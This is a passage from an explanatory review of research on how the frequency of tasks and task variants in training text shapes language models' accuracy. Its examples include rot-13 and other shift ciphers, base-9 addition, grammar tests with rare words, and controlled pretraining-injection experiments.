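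Razeghi and colleagues also tested conversions between units of time, such as hours to minutes, which should be easier than general multiplication because one of the two numbers never changes. In six of the seven conversions, accuracy was still clearly higher for common numbers, and the gap generally grew with more examples in the prompt, so the extra examples mostly helped with common numbers. The seventh was decades to years, which GPT-J converted almost perfectly after 8 examples for both common and rare numbers, probably because it only has to add a zero to the end.

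Common numbers are often easy to multiply by, as 10 and 20 are. The test used about a hundred first numbers, so the most common and least common groups each contain only around ten, and the ease of a few round numbers could account for a good part of the 70-point gap. The size of the numbers can't explain everything, since GPT-J did more than 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23. But Razeghi and colleagues picked that pair as an illustration, and all their results are correlations.

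McCoy and colleagues found much weaker effects of input probability in GPT-4. It correctly encoded 21 percent of ordinary sentences in rot-13, compared with 10 percent of medium-probability sentences and 11 percent of scrambled ones. Input probability made no significant difference when it reversed words, encoded Pig Latin or formed acronyms. When the models had to count emojis instead of letters, GPT-3.5 did worse and GPT-4 did very slightly better.

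They had predicted that input probability would matter only occasionally, when a task depends on something the model can learn only by seeing that particular input. Birthdays are an example, because no rule can derive them from a name. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99 percent of the public figures who appear most often online and 23 percent of those who appear least often. The size of the gap in GPT-J's multiplication suggests that GPT-J relied more on recalling products than on calculating them.

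### Where rare words do little harm

Grammar is a good test of this prediction because some grammatical rules apply to any word and others depend on facts about one word. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt an older test called BLiMP, which consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Victoria finds this book" and the incorrect "Victoria finds these book". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The test covers 67 kinds of contrast.

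White and Arase made new versions of all 67 with nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency bands. Words in the top band occur roughly 3,000 to 300,000 times per billion words of English, and those in the bottom band roughly 16 to 160 times. They tested seven pretrained models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, including the recent Gemma 4.

As expected, every model gave sentences with rarer words a lower probability, but accuracy hardly changed. Between the top and bottom bands, it fell by 0.6 points for the most stable model (from 78.1 to 77.5 percent) and by 2.6 points for the least stable (from 78.6 to 76.0 percent). Rare words lowered the probability of both sentences in a pair, but the grammatical one usually remained more probable.

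Results varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of contrast. Accuracy fell by about 14 points on one set of passive sentences, where the answer depends on whether a verb can take an object. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is correct because people readjust things, while "Splicers weren't flounced" is wrong because nobody flounces anything. A model can't learn this about "flounce" without seeing the word in use. Accuracy also fell when the correct pronoun depended on the gender of a rare noun. It held steady or even rose when a word's visible ending was enough to determine the answer, as in matching a singular subject to a singular verb. White and Arase suggest that common words are sometimes ambiguous in ways that rare words aren't. In "the man bags", for instance, "bags" could be a noun or a verb.

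Part of the models' decline comes from sentences that people also find unclear. Three native speakers judged a sample that included eight kinds of contrast on which the models had declined. When they gave an answer on those contrasts, they were right 97.7 percent of the time in the top band and 87.7 percent in the bottom one. The share of pairs they couldn't decide on rose from about 16 to 33 percent. After White and Arase removed the pairs that at least two of the three speakers had not answered as intended, the models' decline on those contrasts shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

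White and Arase estimated word frequency from a general list rather than from each model's training text, and their task, choosing between two sentences, is easier than writing one. Even so, the study is good evidence against the idea that anything rare in a question must make it harder for a model. A rare word matters very little unless the task requires knowledge about that word.

### Adding in base 9

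Changing the number base changes the rules of a task instead of its contents. The columns of a number stand for ones, tens and hundreds in base 10, but for ones, nines and eighty-ones in base 9, where the highest digit is 8. Addition works the same way in both, except that in base 9 a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 75 + 48 in base 9. In the right-hand column, 5 + 8 is thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so we write 4 and carry 1. In the next column, 7 + 4 + 1 is twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 13. The answer is 134. Converting to base 10 confirms this, since 75 becomes 68, 48 becomes 44, and 134 becomes 112, which is 68 + 44. The natural mistake is to carry at ten instead of nine, which gives the base-10 answer,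 123.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested four models on 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. For every base except 10, they used only sums whose written answer differs from the base-10 answer, so a model that ignored the instruction and added normally would score zero. They tried a plain prompt and one that asked the model to think step by step. Accuracy in percent was:

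| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4, step by step, 16 solved examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | 8.3 | 6.6 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
| Claude 1.3, plain prompt | 22.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 6.6 | 32.4 |
| PaLM 2, plain prompt | 6.4 | 2.2 | 98.7 | 3.4 | 23.4 |

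A model could fail because it didn't understand what base 9 means. To check, Wu and colleagues asked the models which number comes after a given one, which depends on knowing when to carry. GPT-4 was right 90 percent of the time in base 9 and 91 percent in base 11, so it mostly understood the instruction it failed to follow. The other models did worse on this check, so their low scores on the main task are harder to interpret.

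With the plain prompt, all four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use regularly, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to base 10 but which few people use. Familiarity therefore seems to have mattered more than closeness to base 10. Wu and colleagues did not count how often each base appears in text, but nobody is likely to dispute that bases 8 and 16 are more common than 9 and 11.

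The weak point in the comparison, as they acknowledge, is that the bases may differ in difficulty. Base 11 has an extra digit to handle, and sums in base 9 come out slightly longer. But GPT-4 did much better in base 16 than in base 9, even though base 16 has six extra digits. That advantage disappeared on longer sums. With three-digit numbers, GPT-4 scored 33 percent in base 16 and 32 percent in base 9. With four-digit numbers, it scored 9 percent in base 16 and 15 percent in base 9, compared with 83 percent in base 10. GPT-4's skill in base 16 was apparently limited to short sums, which have fewer steps to get wrong and are more likely to appear in the training text.

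One solved example raised GPT-4's score in base 8 from 60 to 97 percent, which suggests that the model could already work in base 8 and the example only prompted it to use that ability. With sixteen examples, it scored above 86 percent in every base, but its scores in bases 9, 11 and 16 were still more than 10 points below its score in base 10, and the gains were leveling off.

GPT-4 also had trouble recognizing a correct base-9 answer. Zeng and colleagues showed it two worked solutions to the same sum, one correct in base 9 and the other a base-10 solution falsely presented as base 9. It chose the correct one 21 percent of the time, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the question asked for base 10 instead, it chose correctly 64 percent of the time. The base-9 score is probably lower than it would be on random sums, because the team had selected sums that GPT-4 got wrong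 unless it saw many examples. When a better prompt made GPT-4 write criteria and its own solution before judging, it scored about 94 percent in both bases. GPT-4 could therefore check the arithmetic, but it tended to choose the more familiar base-10 answer unless it solved the sum itself first.

Addition was one of eleven tasks in Wu and colleagues' study. In another, they asked models to predict the output of programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 scored 74 percent on ordinary Python and 25 percent on this version. In a third task, the models had to work out where objects stood in a room after the experimenters redefined the compass directions. Swapping north with south should be as hard as swapping east with west, but GPT-4 scored 71 percent on the first and 23 percent on the second. Wu and colleagues point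 out that the vertical axis points up in some plotting software and down in others, so programs with north and south swapped are common. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 also did better on the north-south swap, but Claude did better on the east-west swap, which the plotting explanation doesn't predict.

### Changing the rules of arithmetic

These tests of counterfactual tasks all date from 2023. O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, tested newer models, including GPT-5, on arithmetic with altered rules. They took simple calculations from a popular set of school math problems and applied one of nine changes. For example, a plus sign might mean multiplication, every number might have its digits reversed, or the final answer might need converting to another base. The prompt either stated the new rule or gave only solved examples. About a fifth of the questions have the same answer under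 the old and new rules (2 + 2 equals 2 × 2), so a model that ignored the change would score about 20 percent.

One of their experiments helps to explain why counterfactual tasks are hard. They gave models examples in which a familiar sign had a new meaning, without stating the rule. Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 29 percent after 8 examples and 45 percent after 512. When they replaced the signs with arbitrary letters, so that 5 + 4 became "5 A 4", the model still had to work out which operation each symbol stood for, but it scored 96 percent after 8 examples and nearly 100 percent after 512. The difficulty therefore came from familiar signs that no longer had their usual meaning.

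Models don't fail on everything that is rare. Writing addition with a letter, as in "5 A 4", is surely rarer in the training text than any use of the plus sign, but it was easy because no other answer competed with the right one. Base 9 addition is hard at least partly because the usual base-10 answer, such as 123 for 75 + 48, competes with the correct one.

O'Brien and colleagues found further signs of this competition in the wrong answers. With few examples, most of Qwen2.5 72B's mistakes were the ordinary result. With more examples, it made fewer of these mistakes and more failed attempts to apply the new rule. Extra training in mathematics didn't help. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics scored 25 percent after 8 examples, compared with 29 percent for the general version, and unlike the general version, it did not improve with more examples.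 The gap at 8 examples is small, but the specialized model should have scored higher if the obstacle were a lack of mathematical skill.

The same study directly tests base conversion by having the model do an ordinary calculation and write the result in a different base. For example, 123 + 10 = 133, which is written as 205 in base 8 (two sixty-fours, no eights and five ones). Qwen2.5 72B got 44 percent of these right when the prompt stated the base and gave 512 solved examples. Under the same conditions, it got 85 percent right when the rule was to reverse the digits of every number. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that conversion is hard to carry out as well as to discover, which agrees with the earlier results on addition.

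I put less weight on that score than on the others, because the prompts also included the instruction to "always answer using decimal numbers only". The researchers presumably wanted to rule out fractions and words, but the instruction could also mean staying in base 10. The 512 examples should have cleared up the confusion, though perhaps not completely. The score also combines different bases, so it can't show whether models convert more easily into common bases than rare ones.

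GPT-5 did much better overall. Averaged over all nine changes, it scored 84 percent when the prompt stated the rule and gave no examples. When it had to infer the rule, it scored 74 percent from 8 examples and 88 percent from 512, compared with 41 and 51 percent for Qwen2.5 72B. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 benefits from writing out its reasoning before it answers, but they did not test this.

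## Whether frequency is the cause

In nearly all of the comparisons so far, researchers found variants that already differed in frequency and checked whether models did better on the common ones. They did not control how often each variant appeared in the training text, so something else that tends to accompany rarity could explain the results. Rare variants may be harder or break into more awkward tokens. The counts may also be wrong, since most come from corpora used as proxies for the training text.

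A proper test of whether frequency is the cause requires training many models from scratch, with the same task added to each model's training text at a different rate. These injection experiments are expensive, and researchers have run them only with very simple tasks and models far smaller than commercial ones. They show that frequency affects what a model learns, though other factors do too.

### Harder variants, awkward tokens and bad counts

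Difficulty is the most obvious rival explanation. People tend to write about the easy and useful versions of a procedure, so a version could be common because it is easy, and a model could do well on it for the same reason. For shift ciphers, though, difficulty and frequency would lead us to expect opposite results. Decoding a letter shifted by k takes k steps back through the alphabet or 26 − k steps forward, so rot-25 needs one step forward. By this measure rot-13 is the hardest shift, because it takes 13 steps in either direction, but it is also the most common.

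Prabhakar and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode single words in shift ciphers one letter at a time, writing out each step. Accuracy mostly fell as the shift got larger, then recovered between 20 and 25. We would expect this from a model that makes occasional slips and can shift letters in whichever direction is shorter, so difficulty matters. But accuracy jumped at rot-13, where the task should be hardest. GPT-4 also scored almost perfectly on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so the arithmetic was not holding it back.

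Tokenization is a less likely explanation. In the acronym test, McCoy and colleagues matched the common and rare lists token for token, and the gap was still very large. The cipher evidence is a little weaker because, although all the words Prabhakar and colleagues used were two tokens long, their coded forms could still split differently from one shift to the next. Even if rot-13 text did split better than rot-12 text, frequency might be the reason, since tokenizers usually give whole tokens to frequent strings.

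Inaccurate counts are harder to rule out. Random counting errors would normally weaken a relationship between frequency and accuracy rather than create one, and no plausible error would erase a ratio of 60 or 150 to 1. Rankings based on closer counts are less certain. In both C4 and the Pile, the most common version of Pig Latin adds -way to words that begin with a vowel, but McCoy and colleagues mention a 2003 survey in which far more people used -ay. They suggest that habits may have changed since then, or that people write Pig Latin online differently from how they describe it in a survey.

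### The rot-13 puzzle

When GPT-4 answered directly, it did better on rot-1 and rot-3 than on rot-13, the most common shift in C4. If frequency is the cause, it should have done best on rot-13.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the mix of documents in GPT-4's training text may differ from the mix in C4. If a developer removed many forum posts that use rot-13, or added many textbooks that explain rot-1 and rot-3, rot-13 would become rarer relative to rot-1 and rot-3, and nobody outside the company would know.

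Even if the counts are right, the type of document could also matter. A tutorial on rot-3 will often show a coded message next to its solution. Someone who hides a film's ending in rot-13 has no reason to post the plain version beside it. A model gets much better practice at decoding from the tutorial, but McCoy and colleagues counted mentions without distinguishing the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5,000 pages mention rot-13 and 1,000 mention rot-3, but that only one in twenty of the rot-13 pages contains a solved message, compared with half of the rot-3 pages. The model would then see 250 solved messages in rot-13 and 500 in rot-3.

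Difficulty may also contribute, since GPT-4's scores on the three common shifts fall as the shift gets larger. Perhaps frequency determines which shifts a model learns at all, and difficulty affects how well it does them. But GPT-3.5 doesn't fit this account, because it decoded some messages in rot-13 and none in rot-1 or rot-3. Without either model's training data, we can't explain this difference. The open question concerns only the order of the three common shifts, not the gap between them and the other 22.

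### When exact counts mislead

Comparing counts with scores can mislead even when the counts are exact. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with artificial languages. Each language comes from a probabilistic finite automaton, a simple machine that generates random strings by moving between states and adding a symbol at each move. The researchers knew the exact probability of every next symbol, so they could measure a trained model's error one symbol at a time.

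The researchers first measured frequency without controlling it, as most studies do. They built hundreds of machines with 50 states and 10 symbols, drew strings from each, counted how often a chosen symbol occurred and trained a model on the strings. They then repeated the experiment with an algorithm that made a machine produce exactly as many occurrences as they wanted. With this control, a model's error on the symbol fell as the count rose. Without it, the error rose at first, peaked at around 250 occurrences and then fell. The machines that naturally produced very few occurrences of the symbol were easier to learn, so the uncontrolled results alone could wrongly suggest that a little more practice makes a model worse.

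In this case the confounding hid part of frequency's effect. In web text it could just as easily exaggerate the effect, if writers avoid the variants that are hard to learn.

The same study includes a task on which more examples stopped helping transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The task depended on whether a string contained an odd number of b's. An LSTM, an older type of network, kept improving with more examples until its error was about a tenth of the transformers' error.

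### Adding invented tasks to real training text

The most direct evidence comes from *Why Larger Models Learn More*, in which Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues added two invented tasks to the pretraining of OLMo models. They trained models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma.

To make the tasks, they picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each one a number from 0 to 99. The training text never stated these numbers. In the comparison task, each example is two of these tokens followed by a label that depends on which has the lower number. In the example "address analyze pony", the label "pony" means that "address" has a lower number than "analyze". If it didn't, the label would be "provisional". In the modular addition task, the third token's number is the sum of the other two tokens' numbers, minus 100 if the sum is over 99. This is the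 same operation as a shift cipher, with an alphabet of 100 letters instead of 26.

Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The researchers trained models on half of them and tested on the other half, so a model that had only memorized its examples would do badly on the test. The examples replaced the first four tokens of some training sequences, at rates from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. For the comparison task, a rate of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ means one example in each batch of about 4.2 million tokens. The lowest rate means one example every ten batches, or about 5,000 over a full run of 50,000 batches, which is enough to show each training pair once.

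This design rules out all three rival explanations. Only the frequency changes between runs of the same model. The task is equally hard, the tokens are the same, and the researchers know the exact count.

Frequency made a large difference. The larger models learned the comparison task at low frequencies, while the smaller ones learned it only when it was more common. Models of every size learned it sooner when the examples were more frequent. Huang and colleagues compared the invented task with two that already occur in Dolma: adding two numbers below 100, and completing phrases such as "it has increased from 40 to" with a larger number. The models learned these in order of frequency too.

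The larger models also did well on pairs they had never seen, so they had learned something more general than a list of examples. On the comparison task, one model's internal representation placed the 100 tokens in order along a single line. When the researchers replaced a token's position on that line with another token's, the model's answer changed as predicted 96 percent of the time. On modular addition, only larger models that frequently saw the task learned to get new pairs right, and they did so some time after they had fitted the training examples, a delayed generalization that researchers call grokking.

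Model size mattered mainly for rare tasks. When examples of the comparison task were fairly common, at frequencies between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, models of different sizes that were equally good at ordinary text had made similar progress on the task. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the smaller models stopped improving one after another while the larger ones continued. A larger model can therefore compensate for a lower frequency. If this holds for commercial models, each generation should learn variants that were too rare for the previous one to learn.

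Another experiment kept the total number of examples constant and changed only their spacing. The examples came one per batch, 10 in every tenth batch, or 20, 50 or 100 at correspondingly longer intervals. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long gaps left the model worse at the task. A corpus count doesn't include spacing, so two variants with the same count could produce different results if the examples of one came in widely separated clusters.

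The experiments are much smaller and simpler than commercial training. The largest model has 4 billion parameters, and 210 billion tokens is less than 4 percent of what Olmo 3's pretraining used. The tasks take three tokens and always appear in the same format, whereas an explanation of a cipher can be written in many ways. Huang and colleagues also chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo models already learn, so they did not test much rarer ones. They studied task complexity only in a simplified mathematical setting, not in the OLMo runs, because they found it hard to define for natural tasks.

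### Which features a model keeps

In that setting, a network has to learn many tasks at once. Each task consists of features, which are separate pieces of information that help with the task. Each feature has a weight, which measures how much of the task's error disappears when the network represents that feature. The network's width, N, is the number of features it can represent.

Suppose that task k makes up a share πₖ of the training data and that its jth feature has weight λₖⱼ. Leaving out the feature adds πₖλₖⱼ to the average training error. Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility:

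uₖⱼ = πₖ × λₖⱼ.

The total error is the sum of the utilities of the features the network leaves out, so a network of width N minimizes its error by keeping the N features with the highest utility. A feature for a rare task is kept only if it is very useful for that task.

For example, take two tasks whose features both have weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The tasks are equally complex and differ only in frequency. If the rare task makes up 8 percent of the data, its first feature has a utility of 0.08 × 1 = 0.08. The common task's features have utilities of 0.92, 0.92/4 = 0.23, 0.92/9 = 0.102 and so on. The table ranks the features for this case and for a rare task at 1 percent:

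| Rank | Rare task at 8% | Utility | Rare task at 1% | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common, 1st feature | 0.920 | Common, 1st feature | 0.990 |
| 2 | Common, 2nd | 0.230 | Common, 2nd | 0.248 |
| 3 | Common, 3rd | 0.102 | Common, 3rd | 0.110 |
| 4 | **Rare, 1st** | 0.080 | Common, 4th | 0.062 |
| 5 | Common, 4th | 0.058 | Common, 5th | 0.040 |
| 6 | Common, 5th | 0.037 | Common, 6th | 0.028 |
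| 7 | Common, 6th | 0.026 | Common, 7th | 0.020 |
| 8 | **Rare, 2nd** | 0.020 | Common, 8th | 0.015 |
| 9 | Common, 7th | 0.019 | Common, 9th | 0.012 |
| 10 | Common, 8th | 0.014 | **Rare, 1st** | 0.010 |

When the rare task makes up 8 percent of the data, a network of width 4 learns the first feature of the rare task. At 1 percent, the required width is 10. A network of width 9 would use all its capacity on the common task, including a ninth feature that barely helps, and learn nothing about the rare one. With these weights, the required width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the task's frequency, so a task at 0.01 percent would need a width of 100.

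Huang and colleagues tested the rule by training networks of different widths on mixtures of 32 such tasks, and the errors closely matched the predictions. Training for ten times as long did not help a narrow network learn the tasks it had left out. The network had plenty of examples of those tasks, but its limited capacity was taken up by features of the common tasks, which reduced the total error more.

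The rule also accounts for difficulty, because a complex task spreads its weight over many features, which lowers the utility of each. When Huang and colleagues made some tasks more complex than others, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did. A common but complex task could be learned after a rarer, simpler one. This is why it was important for McCoy and colleagues to compare variants with the same steps.

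### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The utility rule describes where training should end up, but not how a small model fails to learn a task that keeps appearing in its training data. Huang and colleagues attribute this failure to interference between the updates from different examples.

After each batch, training updates the model's weights to reduce its error on that batch. When a batch contains an example of a rare task, the update makes the model slightly better at that task. The next batches contain only ordinary text. A small model uses the same weights for ordinary text and the rare task, so the updates from these batches undo the earlier progress before the next rare example arrives. A larger model has room to learn the common tasks well. Once it has, they produce little error and therefore weak updates, so the progress on the rare task lasts long enough for the next example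 to build on it.

Huang and colleagues analyze the simplest case, in which two unrelated tasks compete for a single neuron. When the neuron mostly serves the common task, each update from that task multiplies what remains of the rare-task learning by about 1 − 2η, where η is the size of the update. If η is 0.01, about 36 percent remains after 50 common updates, and less than 2 percent after 200. This explains why long gaps between examples did more harm than short ones. With a second neuron, each task can have its own, which protects the rare-task learning from common updates.

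The researchers also looked for interference in three of the OLMo models. They measured how closely each update lined up with the direction that would improve the comparison task, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the 1-billion-parameter model, updates from ordinary text averaged almost exactly zero and varied little. In the 20-million-parameter model, they averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. Ordinary text therefore kept shifting the small model along the direction it needed for the task. This evidence is more limited than the accuracy results, because it covers one task and only the neurons with the largest gradients.

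### Comparing countries

Huang also worked on a second set of controlled experiments, which used real facts instead of arbitrary tokens. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as which of two countries is larger. They trained small models of 163 million parameters on a mix of text from OLMo 2's pretraining data and sentences that correctly compare two countries.

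A language model can answer these questions without having learned any areas. It might name the country it has seen more often, which works fairly well because large countries get more mentions, or it might always name the first or last country in the question. To find out what a language model was doing at each stage, Chan and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted its choices from the countries' frequencies, their positions in the question and their true areas. If removing one of these factors made the predictions much worse, they took that as a sign that the language model's choices depended on that factor.

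They varied the share of comparison sentences and kept the total amount of text the same:

| Share of comparison sentences | Tokens of them per pass through the data | What the model's choices followed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Frequency, then position |
| 0.01% | About 100,000 | Frequency, then position |
| 0.1% | About 1 million | Frequency, then position, then true area from about step 2,500 |
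| 1% | About 10 million | Frequency, then true area within the first 1,000 steps |

The models learned the task only when the comparison sentences were common enough. To check for memorization, Chan and colleagues trained another model at the 1 percent level with a fifth of the country pairs left out. Its answers followed the true areas about as well on those pairs as on the others.

The amount of text a task needs depends on the model and the task, so these shares aren't general thresholds. In the OLMo runs, one example per batch was about a millionth of the text, a hundredth of the share that was too small here. But the OLMo runs were about a hundred times as long, so the total amount of task text was nearly the same. With that amount, the larger OLMo models could make progress on their simpler task, while the small model in this study learned nothing useful about areas.

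Chan and colleagues also changed how often the names of countries appeared. These frequencies vary widely in natural text. For example, China appears 441 million times in OLMo 2's pretraining data, and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. When they chose texts so that all countries appeared about equally often, the early habit of naming the more common country was much weaker, and the models learned to compare areas sooner. With natural frequencies, some of the habit remained at the end of training, and models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common country.

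These experiments therefore provide causal evidence for two effects that McCoy and colleagues could only infer: how often a task appears affects whether a model learns it, and how often a possible answer appears affects which mistakes the model makes. The evidence for the second effect is weaker because the researchers had to select different documents to even out the mentions, which changed the subject matter as well as the frequencies. The comparison sentences also matched the test questions word for word, which must have made the task easier to learn.

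The full-sized OLMo 2 models went through the same stages in the same order, but the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never reached the last one, comparing the areas of countries. The 13-billion model began to learn this after about 1 trillion tokens and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion, and the largest finished with 84.5 percent accuracy. Nobody altered the training data of these models, so we can't conclude from them that frequency was responsible. The results are consistent with the finding that larger models can learn from sparser examples.

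Competition from a common rule can also temporarily push a model's accuracy below chance. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that this happened in ten small training runs, where it was enough to mix a usual rule of copying something with a rarer rule that overrode it. The effect resembles models giving the ordinary base-10 answer to a base-9 problem, although the paper leaves open how closely its small runs match ordinary pretraining.

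### Why rot-13 does not teach rot-2

These experiments don't fully match the ciphers, because the simplified setting assumes that different tasks share no features. That's reasonable for tasks as different as comparing invented tokens and writing ordinary English, but rot-2 and rot-13 follow the same rule. If a model represented that rule as a single feature, both ciphers would contribute to that feature's utility. If the common and rare tasks in the example above shared their first feature, its utility would be 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, and even a network of width 1 would learn it. The rare variant would then benefit from all the training on the common one.

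GPT-4's failure on rot-2 suggests that this sharing did not happen, or happened too little to be useful. The injection experiments explain why a model may never learn a rare task, but not why it would treat rot-2 and rot-13 as separate tasks. Researchers could test whether a model learns each shift separately by adding shift ciphers to its pretraining data, making some shifts common and others rare, and leaving some out. If the model could decode the missing shifts, it would have learned the general rule.

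## Stored examples and general procedures

A model that can decode rot-13 may have learned the general rule for shifting letters or something that works only for rot-13. Its score on rot-13 could be the same either way, but its score on a shift it had never seen would be very different. Researchers have looked for signs of each in models' mistakes, in their training documents and in the networks themselves. They have mostly found a mixture of stored knowledge of common cases and a procedure that extends to unfamiliar ones, though less reliably.

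### Four ways to decode a message

Prabhakar and colleagues describe four ways a model might decode a shift cipher. Each would produce a different pattern of accuracy across the 25 shifts.

A model with an exact symbolic rule would subtract the shift from every letter and never slip, so it would decode every shift perfectly.

A model with a noisy step-by-step rule would move along the alphabet one place at a time and sometimes make a mistake. If each move succeeds with probability p and each letter takes m moves, the model gets a seven-letter word right with probability p^(7m). The value of m is the shift k if the model only counts backward, or the smaller of k and 26 − k if it takes the shorter way around the alphabet.

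A model that relied on memorization would decode the shifts it had seen in training and fail on the rest. Its accuracy on each shift would depend on how often that shift appeared in the training text, with a peak at 13.

A model that chose the most probable answer would tend to produce words that are common in ordinary text, so its accuracy would depend more on the word than on the shift.

The table compares these predictions, using an invented success rate of 99 percent per move for the noisy rule:

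| How the model decodes | Rot-1 | Rot-12 | Rot-13 | Rot-25 | A shift absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy rule, backward only | 93% | 43% | 40% | 17% | Worse for larger shifts |
| Noisy rule, shorter direction | 93% | 43% | 40% | 93% | Worse for shifts near 13 |
| Memorization | High | Low | Highest | Low | Fails |
| Most probable answer | Varies by word | Varies by word | Varies by word | Varies by word | Right only for probable words |

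A model can do several of these at once. It might work through the alphabet imperfectly, for example, and also favor real words.

### Shift ciphers with written steps

To find out which patterns models follow, Prabhakar and colleagues collected seven-letter strings that GPT-4's tokenizer splits into a three-letter token and a four-letter token. They sorted the strings into five groups by the probability GPT-2 assigned them. The most probable group contained words such as "mariner" and "shrines", and the least probable contained strings such as "xcbrouw". The researchers tested GPT-4 on 100 strings from each group in all 25 shifts, for a total of 12,500 coded strings.

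They wrote several prompts. The standard prompt described the cipher and gave one solved example. The letter prompt showed the example decoded one letter at a time. The arithmetic prompt listed a number for each letter and showed how to subtract the shift and convert the result back into a letter. In the number prompt, the model received a sequence of numbers instead of letters and had to subtract the shift from each.

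GPT-4 averaged 32 percent with the letter prompt, compared with zero on most shifts when it answered directly. Its near-perfect scores with the number prompt show that it could carry out the general rule, even for rare shifts. If it had applied that rule to letters, it would have scored nearly perfectly with the letter prompt too. The arithmetic prompt supplied everything needed to apply the rule to letters, and it raised accuracy above the letter prompt, but GPT-4 still did best on rot-13. A model can therefore have a general procedure in one form and fail to use it reliably in another.

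Accuracy falls at larger shifts and recovers between 20 and 25, which fits the noisy rule if the model can go either way round the alphabet. GPT-4's wrong letters support this explanation. Decoding rot-20 means going back 20 places or forward 6, but GPT-4 often went back 6, the shorter distance in the wrong direction. Prabhakar and colleagues found the same kind of error for shifts of 21, 22 and 23.

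They attribute the jump in accuracy at rot-13 to memorization, since this shift is common but not easy. Another possible reason is that shifting 13 places in either direction gives the same letter, so confusing the two directions, which lowers GPT-4's accuracy on other shifts, doesn't cause errors on this one.

They then fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's answers:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ log P(input) + β₂ log P(output) + β₃ F(k) + β₄ k + β₅ min(k, 26 − k).

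F(k) is how often shift k appears in C4. A significant effect of F(k) would suggest memorization, an effect of P(output) would suggest that the model favors probable answers, and an effect of the last term would suggest noisy steps. All three effects were highly significant, as was the effect of shift size (p < 10⁻¹⁵ for each). The probability of the coded input was the only predictor without a highly significant effect. With thousands of answers, even a small effect could reach significance, so the sizes of the differences are more informative than the p-values.

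On rot-13, GPT-4 got 26 percent of the least probable strings right and 70 percent of the most probable ones. Prabhakar and colleagues also compared the letters that GPT-4 wrote in its steps with its final answer, which should simply join those letters together. These are the counts out of 100:

| | Rot-4, probable | Rot-4, improbable | Rot-13, probable | Rot-13, improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
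| Written letters all correct | 26 | 21 | 16 | 16 |
| Final answer correct | 53 | 8 | 70 | 26 |
| Letters wrong, answer correct | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |
| Letters correct, answer wrong | 7 | 14 | 1 | 9 |

GPT-4's final answer often differed from what its own steps spelled out. For example, it might answer STAY when the steps spelled STAZ. Such changes help when the right answer is an ordinary word and hurt when it isn't, which explains most of the difference in accuracy between probable and improbable strings.

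The improbable strings also provide the best evidence that GPT-4 had stored something specific to rot-13. After writing at least one wrong letter, it still reached the right answer for 19 improbable strings in rot-13 but only 1 in rot-4. A preference for real words can't explain how it recovered a string like "xcbrouw". Confusing forward and backward shifts, which is harmless in rot-13, can't explain these recoveries either, because the written letters would still have been correct. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could reach a rot-13 answer either through the letters it wrote or directly from the coded text, but could reach a rot-4 answer only through the written letters.

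The general part of GPT-4's ability depended on writing out the letters. When the researchers told it to work through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each letter, accuracy fell to about the level it reached when answering directly. Errors in the solved example made little difference, even when the example used a shift of 14 and the description gave 13, so the example seems to have mattered mainly for its format.

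These results predict that on a shift that was rare or absent in its training data, GPT-4 will partly succeed if it writes out the letters and fail almost completely if it doesn't. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends, but the study covers only one task.

### Base64 without written reasoning

Later models can do more without writing any steps. *Base64Bench*, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether they can convert text to and from base64 when they give only the answer. Base64 writes every three characters as 24 binary digits, splits those into four groups of six and replaces each group with one of 64 symbols, so "Cat" becomes "Q2F0".

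The benchmark has 1,700 strings of 34 kinds, from common words to long random keys. Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted 75.9 percent without mistakes, Claude Sonnet 4 73.7 percent, and GPT-5, at its lowest reasoning setting, 65.8 percent. Many failures were nearly correct. Counting answers that were 95 percent similar to the right one as correct raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to 91.6 percent.

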